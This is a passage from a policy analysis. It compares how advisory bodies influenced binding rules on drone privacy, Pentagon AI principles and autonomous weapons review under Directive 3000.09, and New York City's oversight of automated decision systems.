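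It is harder to say how much of this the committee caused. Congress had ordered work on remote identification before the committee existed, and the Department of Transportation's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* bases the final rule on another act of Congress, from 2018. The FAA also rejected the committee's best-known recommendation. EPIC had asked as early as 2015 for drones to broadcast their registration numbers, but its reason was privacy, whereas Congress was responding to the police. The rule reveals who is flying, as EPIC wanted, but not whether the drone has a camera.

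### What the privacy best practices asked

On 15 February 2015 President Obama told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to convene a discussion of drones and privacy. NTIA had no authority to turn the result into a rule. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*, the official record, states that the group was "not an advisory committee", because no agency would seek its advice on policy. NTIA provided a forum for the participants to negotiate with one another. The civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, the law firm Hogan Lovells and the internet trade association NetChoice each drafted a text. Participants merged drafts in December 2015 and settled on a final version on 18 May 2016.

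NTIA's *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (UAS stands for "unmanned aircraft systems") asks drone operators to do five things:

- Tell people in advance, where practicable, when and where a drone may collect data about them, and publish a privacy policy.
- Avoid recording people who can reasonably expect privacy, avoid watching anyone continuously, and limit flights over private property.
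- Restrict how they use and share the data.
- Keep the data secure.
- Follow the law and their own policies.

Most of these requests have qualifications. Operators should make "a reasonable effort" not to keep data longer than necessary, and should avoid continuous surveillance unless they have consent or "a compelling need". One of the firmest provisions asks operators to get consent before using the data to decide whether somebody gets a job or credit. An appendix for hobbyists says that the guidelines are voluntary ("No one is forcing you to obey them"), and news organisations are exempt from all of them.

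How the practices define the data they cover may matter more than the qualifications. They apply only to data that identify a particular person, and they exclude data that an operator is unlikely to link to a name or other identifying details. Suppose a delivery drone films a woman sunbathing in her garden, and the company does not intend to find out who she is. Even if the video shows her face clearly, the company could argue that the limits on keeping and sharing it do not apply.

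### Supporters and critics

NTIA lists 21 supporters, including Amazon, Intel, Google's research company X, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several media associations. Three privacy or digital rights groups also signed up: the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Future of Privacy Forum and New America's Open Technology Institute. DJI and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main organisation for American model aircraft flyers, submitted statements but are not on the list.

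The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now refused to endorse the document. They had proposed stronger wording before the final meeting, but the other participants rejected it. In *Industry-Dominated Group Writes Drone Privacy "Best Practices" That Don't Deserve the Name*, Jay Stanley (2016) of the ACLU objected most to the exception for a "compelling need". He could not think of a good reason for a company to follow people continuously without their consent, and asked why Amazon, which he understood had led the negotiations for industry, would not rule this out. He thought companies should follow the practices as a bare minimum, but he wanted NTIA to reject the document and continue the talks.

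The Future of Privacy Forum (2016) defended the qualifications as giving small operators and hobbyists some flexibility. The argument is reasonable for the rule on advance notice, since a teenager with a drone in a park can hardly warn everybody who walks past. It does not justify an exception for continuous surveillance that also covers Amazon. The document already adjusts several duties to "the size and complexity of the operator", and the same adjustment could have limited this exception.

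AUVSI, the trade association for makers and users of unmanned vehicles, argued that self-governance can be more practical and effective for a new industry than "the slow and cumbersome process of legislation and regulation". But the FAA produced a binding rule on registration in eight weeks, while the voluntary privacy process took 13 months. AUVSI's argument is stronger if the alternative was a new act of Congress, which could have taken far longer.

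The best practices also include an argument that making them compulsory might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because taking and publishing pictures is a form of expression. This is a serious objection to limits on photographing public places, but it is much less convincing against rules on storing data securely or on using drone footage to refuse somebody a loan.

### Whether any duty followed

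Officials welcomed the document. Next TV's *Journalists Get Drone Best Practices Carve-Out* reports that Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker congratulated the participants and said the practices would help the industry grow and build consumer trust. According to the document, the practices were not intended as a template for legislation.

The one indirect way to enforce the practices was through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that can act against companies for unfair or deceptive conduct. Wiley's *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices* warned that a company that publicly promised to follow the practices and then broke them might face FTC action. This gives a cautious company a reason not to make that promise. The practices also do not require anyone to report or audit what operators do, so outsiders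 cannot easily tell whether companies follow them.

In 2018 Congress declared that commercial drone operators should have a written, public privacy policy, but it did not require one. It made it an unfair and deceptive practice for a commercial operator to break a policy it already had. An operator with no policy still had no new federal duty to protect the people it filmed. The 2016 best practices had also asked operators to publish a policy, and they may have helped to make the idea familiar. But privacy policies were already standard for websites and apps, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

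Texas restricted surveillance by drone in 2013, and Florida and California passed laws against intrusive drone photography in 2015. These laws came before the best practices and so cannot have resulted from them. The laws may instead have influenced the best practices, because the participants had surveys of state drone laws among their papers in 2015. The best practices remained largely symbolic at federal level, but people in some states could already sue an operator who spied on them.

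### Why only registration became binding

Existing legal authority explains most of the difference. The FAA already had a statute requiring owners to register aircraft and needed advice only on how to apply it. NTIA had no comparable statute on privacy. Congress left companies out of the Privacy Act of 1974 and has not passed a general privacy law for them since. EPIC believed the FAA could have written privacy rules for drones itself and sued the agency, but a court dismissed the case in 2018 because EPIC had not shown that it had standing to sue.

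A court found that the FAA had no power to register many of the hobbyists it meant to cover. The rule survived for them only because Congress reversed the decision about seven months later. Congress never acted with the same urgency on drone privacy.

The task force's advice was easy to adopt because the FAA could copy its 250-gram threshold into a regulation, which it could not do with a vague phrase from the privacy advice such as "a compelling need". But some of the privacy practices were just as easy to turn into law. A legislature could require every commercial operator to publish a privacy policy, or forbid employers to use drone footage in hiring decisions, without defining anything as difficult as a reasonable expectation of privacy. Vague wording therefore cannot fully explain why the privacy advice stayed voluntary.

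The tight deadline does not by itself explain why registration became binding. The task force had a month, and the approaching Christmas sales discouraged its members from reopening their compromises. The remote identification rule is also binding, though it was made without such pressure, more than four years after Congress's first instruction.

Industry interest is harder to separate from the other causes. Registration cost owners $5 and cost retailers almost nothing once the FAA had decided against requiring it at the point of sale, which retailers had opposed as slow and expensive. Commercial drone companies also had a reason to want reckless hobbyists identified, since a serious accident could have led to tighter limits on everyone. Strict privacy rules would have restricted what the same companies could do with their data, and no text could reach consensus in the Commerce Department's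 process without their agreement. The FAA, by contrast, could overrule companies it disagreed with, as it did with Wing over remote identification.

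## Military drones and autonomous weapons: the Pentagon's AI principles

The FAA could register civilian drones only because Congress had given it authority over aircraft owners. The US Department of Defense needs no new law to decide how its staff develop and use weapons, because it can give them orders. In 2018 its leaders asked an advisory board for principles on artificial intelligence. They adopted the board's five principles with small changes in 2020, and in 2023 the department made AI in weapons subject to them. But the department can also withdraw its orders, and in June 2026 President Trump told it to rewrite the policy that contains the principles.

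### What the board proposed and what the department adopted

The Defense Innovation Board is an independent committee that advises the department on technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it at the time. The request came a few months after thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The department wanted such companies as suppliers, so it had a practical reason to publish principles. Its 2018 AI strategy, as quoted in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, had also promised "guiding principles for using AI in a lawful and ethical manner". The department would probably have published some principles even without the board.

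The board spent 15 months on the study. It consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired four-star generals, held two public sessions at universities and received almost 200 pages of comments. It also tested the principles on realistic scenarios and in a classified session. The principles it produced in October 2019 were easy to accept because they did not rule out any weapon or use of AI and, the board wrote, grew out of commitments the department already had, such as the law of war. The board wrote that they were meant "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities".

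Secretary of Defense Mark Esper approved the principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* credits the board's recommendations and thanks its members. The five headings and their order stayed the same, but the wording under each changed.

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 | Main difference |
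|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | Personnel answer for "development, deployment, and use" | No mention of outcomes |
| Equitable | "Avoid unintended bias" that would harm people | "Minimize unintended bias" | Weaker verb, but wider scope |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the system | "Relevant personnel" understand it | Includes people who use the system |
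| Reliable | Tests of "safety, security, and robustness" | Tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" | Effectiveness in place of robustness |
| Governable | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "The ability to disengage or deactivate" | Silent on who or what switches the system off |

The department also changed the board's "should" to "will", which makes the principles sound more like orders. But it weakened them by replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness". A system can be effective in the conditions its designers expected without being robust enough to keep working when those conditions change.

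The change to the last principle matters most because it concerns a system that is already going wrong. Suppose an uncrewed armed patrol boat mistakes a ferry for a target while an enemy is jamming its radio. A sailor on shore may see the mistake but cannot send the boat a command. An automatic cut-off could still stop the attack, for instance by blocking fire outside an agreed area. But if the cut-off relied on the boat's own recognition software, it would not detect the error, and only a person could. A safe design therefore needs both an automatic cut-off and a way for a person to stop the boat. The board's version listed both, although it joined them with "or", which would have let developers choose one. The adopted text mentions neither, so developers could comply with a remote switch that fails whenever the enemy jams the radio.

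The board had also singled out "escalatory" behaviour, such as a system firing a missile in response to a warning shot. The department dropped the word, though its broader phrase "unintended behavior" still covers such a case.

### Directive 3000.09

The department already had a policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself. Its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody intended to target.

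The board probably took one phrase from the directive, which was seven years older than the board's report. Since 2012 the directive has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the board's first principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment". An analyst who compared the board's report only with later versions of the directive might mistake this phrase for evidence of the board's influence.

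The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A new autonomous weapon goes through these steps:

1. The armed service that wants the weapon decides whether it needs a senior review.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials check the design. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify, among other things, that attacks will stay within the time and area the commander intends, that test plans exist and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
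3. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the system. They look for behaviour nobody anticipated, and they confirm that the AI can be reprogrammed quickly.
4. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. They check the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review.
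5. If the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on whether it counts as autonomous. A missile that homes in on a specific group of tanks that an operator has chosen is only semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group, so it needs both senior reviews. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is also autonomous, but it is exempt from review if an operator supervises it and the ship has a crew. The exemption covers only defense against equipment, so it excludes a gun that would select people as targets.

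The directive also leaves out mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive calls for failures to be kept to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk, but it does not set an acceptable failure rate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no clear definition either.

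For weapons, the directive makes up for much of what the department removed from the board's principle on switching systems off. A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Weapon controls must also include clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. But software that only recommends targets to a human is arguably not a weapon system, so the general principle may be the only rule on how to stop it.

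### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon added the board's principles to the directive in January 2023. The revised text repeats all five in their 2020 wording and requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with them. Officials must verify this in both senior reviews. The department's research and AI offices must work out "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the principles. Another clause calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which resembles the principle on traceability.

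The board influenced the wording of the revised directive more than its policy. The wording passed from the board's report through Esper's memorandum to the directive, which cites the memorandum by date. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the update, had pointed out that the 2012 text predated the AI principles, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. But the Department of Defense announcement also gave more routine reasons for the revision, including a requirement to reissue directives within certain periods. Breaking Defense quotes a description of the revision as "not a major policy change", and the directive still does not prohibit any particular weapon.

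A directive is an order inside the department, and a programme manager who skips a review it requires may lose the programme. But no outside regulator enforces the directive, people harmed by a weapon would struggle to sue under it, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It is therefore not binding law in the sense used so far, though it is more than symbolic because it changed what officials have to do.

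Congress has attached one legal duty to the directive. A statute summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days about any waiver, including the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. But the duty depends on what the directive requires. If a new version required fewer reviews, fewer weapons would need a waiver, and Congress would receive fewer notices without having changed the law.

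### Effects on engineering and the limits of public evidence

Several Pentagon offices turned the principles into tools. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published guidelines with worksheets for planning, developing and deploying an AI system. The department published an implementation strategy in 2022 and an online toolkit in 2023 that takes project teams through questions about risks, testing and responsibility. These tools exist because of the principles and refer to them by name.

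The board's effect on testing and staff is harder to separate from other causes. Besides the principles, it made 12 recommendations, including better test methods, reliability benchmarks, more training and a ranking of AI uses by risk. The 2023 directive makes named officials responsible for test standards and for training and certifying testers. Any military buying AI would need test standards and trained testers, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the board's advice led to these requirements.

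Public evidence is thinnest on actual weapons. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the directive's full review. Perhaps nobody had built a weapon that needed it, or the exemptions covered everything the services wanted. Developers may also have avoided designs that required approval from three senior officials, in which case the directive would have influenced weapons without any review taking place. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

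The revision also created a working group to support the reviewers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Nine months later, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore do not know how many weapons have passed, whether officials have ever refused one, or whether any of the five principles has changed a design. No public document shows a contract that specified a cut-off because of the governability principle, or a weapon that failed a test against it, though either would be good evidence that the principle had an effect.

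In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, roughly in half. Under the directive, this office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

### Dutch and French advice

Two European governments also sought advice on autonomous weapons and used it mainly in diplomacy. In October 2015 the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs and the country's advisory committee on international law published a joint report on "meaningful human control". The two bodies defined an autonomous weapon more narrowly than the Pentagon did, as one that selects and attacks targets matching set criteria after humans decide to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. They thought humans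 could keep meaningful control over such a weapon if they chose the target type, the weapon and the area with a good understanding of the consequences. They advised against an international moratorium, which they considered unworkable.

The Dutch government accepted the main conclusions of the advice in March 2016 and later presented the councils' definition at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The advice became the Dutch negotiating position but did not lead to a Dutch statute.

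In April 2021, France's defence ethics committee, a standing body of civilian and military members, advised that France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could use weapons with some autonomous functions under conditions. The committee counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it could change its own rules of operation and act without commanders assessing the situation. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that, so France would sacrifice little by renouncing it. The advice also confirmed a decision already made. In 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, had declared that France would not leave life and death to a fully autonomous machine.

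The committee's distinction did prove useful in Geneva. In 2022 France, the Netherlands, Germany and four other European countries proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

The three positions classify the drone that searches an area for tanks differently. The Pentagon considers it autonomous even if an operator can recall it, while under the Dutch definition it is autonomous only if nobody can. The French committee does not consider it fully autonomous in either case, as long as it keeps to the rules its commanders gave it. The advice did not require any of the three governments to give up this drone.

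### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a different meaning in an AI strategy of 9 January 2026. He rejected models he regarded as ideologically tuned and wanted models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The Arms Control Association reports that suppliers would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The board had treated the law as a minimum and added further principles, whereas under Hegseth's strategy the law is the main limit and acting responsibly includes keeping suppliers from adding others.

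The new contract policy led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February (Human Rights Watch, *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026) and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a court in California had ruled a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

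On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave Defense Secretary Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had not previously had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum addresses Hegseth as secretary of war because the department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.

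The memorandum justifies the change by saying that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. It also says that rivals are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that no company should be able to disable or degrade a system that troops depend on during a mission.

Much of the board's advice has a counterpart in the memorandum. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", commanders remain accountable, and "controllability" includes the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The memorandum also restores robustness, which the department had left out of the principles in 2020. It has no real equivalent to the principle on bias. It forbids embedding "ideological bias" in AI, which is a different concern from bias such as a recognition system mistaking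 civilians for fighters more often in one region than in another. The memorandum does not mention the five principles, but it orders agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with it, so the department could rewrite the principles as well as the directive.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive was public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is still the latest available. The department could have finished a new text without releasing it. That would break with practice, since it cleared the 2023 version for public release, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

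The department is expanding its use of autonomous weapons without waiting for a new directive. It plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Requiring two senior reviews for each new autonomous weapon, and another after every substantial change, hinders that mission more than it would a programme that produces one missile in ten years.

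### Critics, defenders and the defence bill

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He worried that a hurried revision would weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that a country hosting American forces might close its bases or airspace to them if a weapon harmed civilians there, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing such harm. He asked what safeguards the new directive would contain and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

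Civil liberties groups objected to the policy as a whole. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI may choose targets faster than people can verify them, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

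A defence official answered such concerns in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June. The official said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", and that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The first statement matches the board's first principle, but the second is at odds with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human input and sets out how officials may approve them. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but a commander can exercise that judgment when launching the weapon, before it has found a target.

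Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and has since left the Pentagon, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy. This is a fair argument about weapons that might fail in battle or hit their own side, since no commander wants those, but it is less reassuring about errors that mainly harm foreign civilians. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, defended frequent revision, arguing that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months.

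Some of the disagreement is about what the directive should cover. NOTUS reports that American forces used AI models to help identify targets in the war with Iran, and that they mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data. The directive's senior reviews cover weapons that choose targets themselves, so they may not cover software that prepares a target list for an officer to approve. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure.

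In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, Democrats had written most of the text on autonomous weapons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's draft, June 2026 |
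|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping an attack | Procedures to deactivate functions; override only for weapons designed for supervision | Supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| Records | Data sources that personnel can audit | Records of the data and logic behind each target selection |
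| Failures in service | Monitoring by the service that owns the weapon | A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific provision | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |

The draft's rules on intervention are closer to the board's 2019 proposal than the department's own principle is. But they would require a way for people to stop a weapon, whereas the board would have accepted an automatic cut-off alone. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, make clear that the rules have several likelier sources than the board, including Senator Mark Kelly, who contributed a provision on human authority over lethal force.

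NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain what an appropriate level of human judgment would look like in practice. The draft also relies on the testing office that faces the large budget cut. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill, which was still unfinished in early December. If the Senate's provisions become law, the department can still revise its directive every year, but it will need a vote in Congress to abolish the reviews.

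## New York City's task force on automated decisions

In May 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed a task force on automated decision systems, such as programs that match pupils to schools, look for fraud or predict where crimes will happen. The mayor can order most city agencies to change how they use software. The task force was the first of its kind in the United States, and it delivered little of what the City Council had asked for. Its failure is unusually well recorded because members publicly criticised the process while it was under way, and a coalition of outside groups published its own history of the task force.

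### From source code to a task force

*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) gives the fullest account of how the task force came about. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, produced it as a "shadow report", an outside counterpart to the official one, and 22 organisations endorsed it. It cites letters and hearing transcripts, but it is not neutral, because its editor, Rashida Richardson, had testified at the hearing on the original bill and AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force.

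James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, introduced the bill in August 2017 because he could not explain to constituents how the city's algorithms had reached decisions about them. The bill would have required agencies to publish the source code of any automated system they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test it. Two weeks later, ProPublica and the *New York Times* revealed that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases.

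At a crowded hearing in October, most public witnesses supported the bill. City officials doubted that agencies could carry it out, and warned that publishing the code would make the city's systems less secure and let people "game" them. One later draft dropped the requirement to publish source code, but required a public list of every system and its purpose, and added a task force. On 7 December, after further negotiations, the sponsors removed all the disclosure duties and kept only the task force. The council passed this version 47–0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

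The law gave the task force 18 months to recommend:

- criteria for deciding which systems its procedures should cover
- a way for people to get an explanation of a decision that affects them
- a way to find out whether a system disproportionately affects people of a particular race, age, sex or other protected group
- a way to help people harmed by such a system
- a way to tell the public how each system works and how the city uses it
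- whether agencies could archive the systems and their data

These were requests for working procedures, so the task force had a more practical assignment than most ethics commissions. But the New York City Council also wrote into the law that nothing in it "shall require compliance with the task force's recommendations", and the law gave members no power to demand information from agencies.

### The quarrel over the definition

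The task force had 17 members and three chairs. The chairs were city officials, and several members worked for agencies that used automated systems, including the police and the child welfare agency. The others were mainly academics, lawyers and campaigners.

The task force's members spent much of their time discussing what counted as an automated decision system. Local Law 49 covered any "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies used to make decisions or help make them. In its official report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) pointed out that, read literally, this could include adding up a column in a spreadsheet and acting on the total. Some members feared that such a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the council had been worried about, while others feared that a narrower one would let important systems escape review.

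Whittaker belonged to the second group. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she argued that a system's purpose and context should decide whether it counts, so even a spreadsheet should sometimes count. A spreadsheet formula that ranks families for emergency housing can affect people more than an advanced model that predicts which office printers will break.

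The members never agreed on another definition. At a public forum on 30 May 2019, the chairs announced that they had recently published a checklist for identifying systems, but it became clear that members disagreed about its content. The final report instead proposed sorting systems by priority, based on factors such as the size and permanence of their effects, their use of personal information, how easy they were to explain, and whether they used machine learning.

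Sorting by priority was a sensible way to deal with the problem, and the European AI Act also puts heavier duties on riskier systems. But the task force did not rank its considerations. The housing formula scores high on its effects and the printer model on its technology, and the task force left a future city office to decide which should come first.

### The refusal of information

Outside members repeatedly asked which systems the city was using. In April 2019, almost a year after their appointment, two of them complained to the City Council that the city had not identified "even a single system" (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). The day before the hearing, officials had suggested for the first time that they might provide two examples, but they gave no date.

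The two computing researchers also described a practical method the task force had begun to develop. Developers and operators would fill in "ADS Cards" with details about each automated decision system (ADS). The city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons the two members said "remain unclear". They asked the council to give the task force a legal right to information if the city would not cooperate, and more time if needed.

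At the same hearing, the chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said the city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list of systems. A week later, AI Now published its own list, drawn from news reports and public documents.

The public also had little chance to contribute, although the official report describes the effort to involve them as "robust". According to Richardson, the first public forum did not take place until 30 April 2019, and the organisers ended the public comments half an hour early. The task force later held community meetings that it did not advertise on its website.

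### The city's defence

City officials argued that they had to protect residents' privacy, public safety, computer security and suppliers' commercial secrets. The task force eventually worked out a procedure for legal review and examined four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Laura Feyer, a spokeswoman for City Hall, cited these examples to MuckRock. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), she said the report reflected "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations".

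An agency can have good reason to withhold some details. If a benefits agency published the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, dishonest applicants could avoid the check. But the agency could still disclose that it uses such a program, what the program is for and what kinds of data it analyses. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that privacy and security mattered, but said the task force could not weigh them against transparency without basic facts about actual systems.

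The vague definition is a better defence, because nobody can list every spreadsheet in a large city government. But the council solved much of this problem two years later. Its reporting law of 2022, reproduced in AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, covers tools based on artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or similar methods that materially affect people's rights, benefits or safety, and excludes calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets. These limits make a list manageable, but they probably leave out the housing formula, as Whittaker had feared.

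### What the task force recommended

The task force collected more than 400 suggestions and reduced them to eight main recommendations with 27 more detailed ones. The most important called for a central "Organizational Structure" to guide agencies. The other recommendations depended heavily on this office, which would write the guidelines, choose the priorities, design the assessments and educate the public.

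Suppose a mother wants to know why the child welfare agency picked her case for extra review. The agency has used a tool that considers neighbourhood and family size. The council had asked for a procedure for getting her an explanation. The task force recommended that agencies answer through their existing channels, following guidelines that the new office would write on what they could lawfully share. It did not say whether she should learn that her neighbourhood had counted against her, or how soon she should get an answer.

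The advice on discrimination had the same weakness. The task force wanted agencies to compare a system's results and errors across groups. If a tool wrongly flagged 10 of every 100 safe families in one group and 20 in another, this comparison would reveal the difference. MuckRock's report that the task force made no specific recommendations for addressing bias was therefore slightly too harsh. But the task force did not say how large a difference would require an agency to act, or who could make the agency stop using the tool. It also raised practical questions about archiving and left most of them unanswered.

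Some members had wanted the office to have enforcement powers, and some had wanted agencies to report much more detail. Others objected, and the task force published only what everyone could accept. The official report defends this on the grounds that the technology was changing quickly and broad agreement gave the advice the best chance of success. But requiring consensus also let officials from the agencies under discussion keep stricter proposals out of the report. Whittaker told WNYC that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

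### The algorithms officer and the reporting law

De Blasio acted on the main recommendation on 19 November 2019, the day he released the report, by signing an executive order that created an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. His office described the post as "a centralized resource on algorithms for agencies and the public", and the task force had also called for "a centralized resource". The matching words and dates are good evidence of a connection, but the mayor's own officials had led the task force, so they may have planned the post before the members recommended it.

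The city cut the post in 2022 under the next mayor, Eric Adams, and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. Like the Pentagon's directive, the post depended only on an executive's order, so a successor could end it without a vote.

The reporting law has lasted longer. Peter Koo, a former chair of the council's technology committee, introduced it on 26 November 2019, a week after the task force's report. According to the certificate on the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35 of 2022* (2022), the council passed it on 15 December 2021 and the mayor returned it unsigned a month later. Each agency must report every year the name and purpose of each algorithmic tool it has used, the data involved, how it uses the results, and any supplier's role. The mayor's staff compile the reports by the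 end of March. Agencies may leave out information if disclosing it would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an investigation.

The task force had recommended reports too, but it wanted to start with the highest-priority tools, whereas the law covers every qualifying tool. The task force had also suggested reporting technical choices and the results of assessments. The law does not require these details, so an agency can report that it uses a risk score without disclosing whether anyone has tested it for bias.

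The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026), the fourth annual report, includes a record number of agencies and tools. The increase may reflect better reporting, wider use of AI or both. The council has described compliance as inconsistent, according to Government Technology.

In 2023, the office of the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in a sample of city agencies that included the police and the education department. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the auditors' recommendations by the time of their follow-up in 2026. The city had written definitions, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But the assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to declare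 their own tools. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns, although the task force had recommended an online portal for such concerns in 2019.

### The GUARD Act

On 25 November 2025 the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. All three became law, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*:

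- Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. It must assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, receive questions and complaints from the public, and take corrective action.
- Local Law 193 requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that buy, develop or use AI affecting the public. The New York City Council says these will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
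- Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before their use.

The public list will include only the systems the office has assessed. Readers will still need the annual reports under the 2022 law to find the other systems agencies use.

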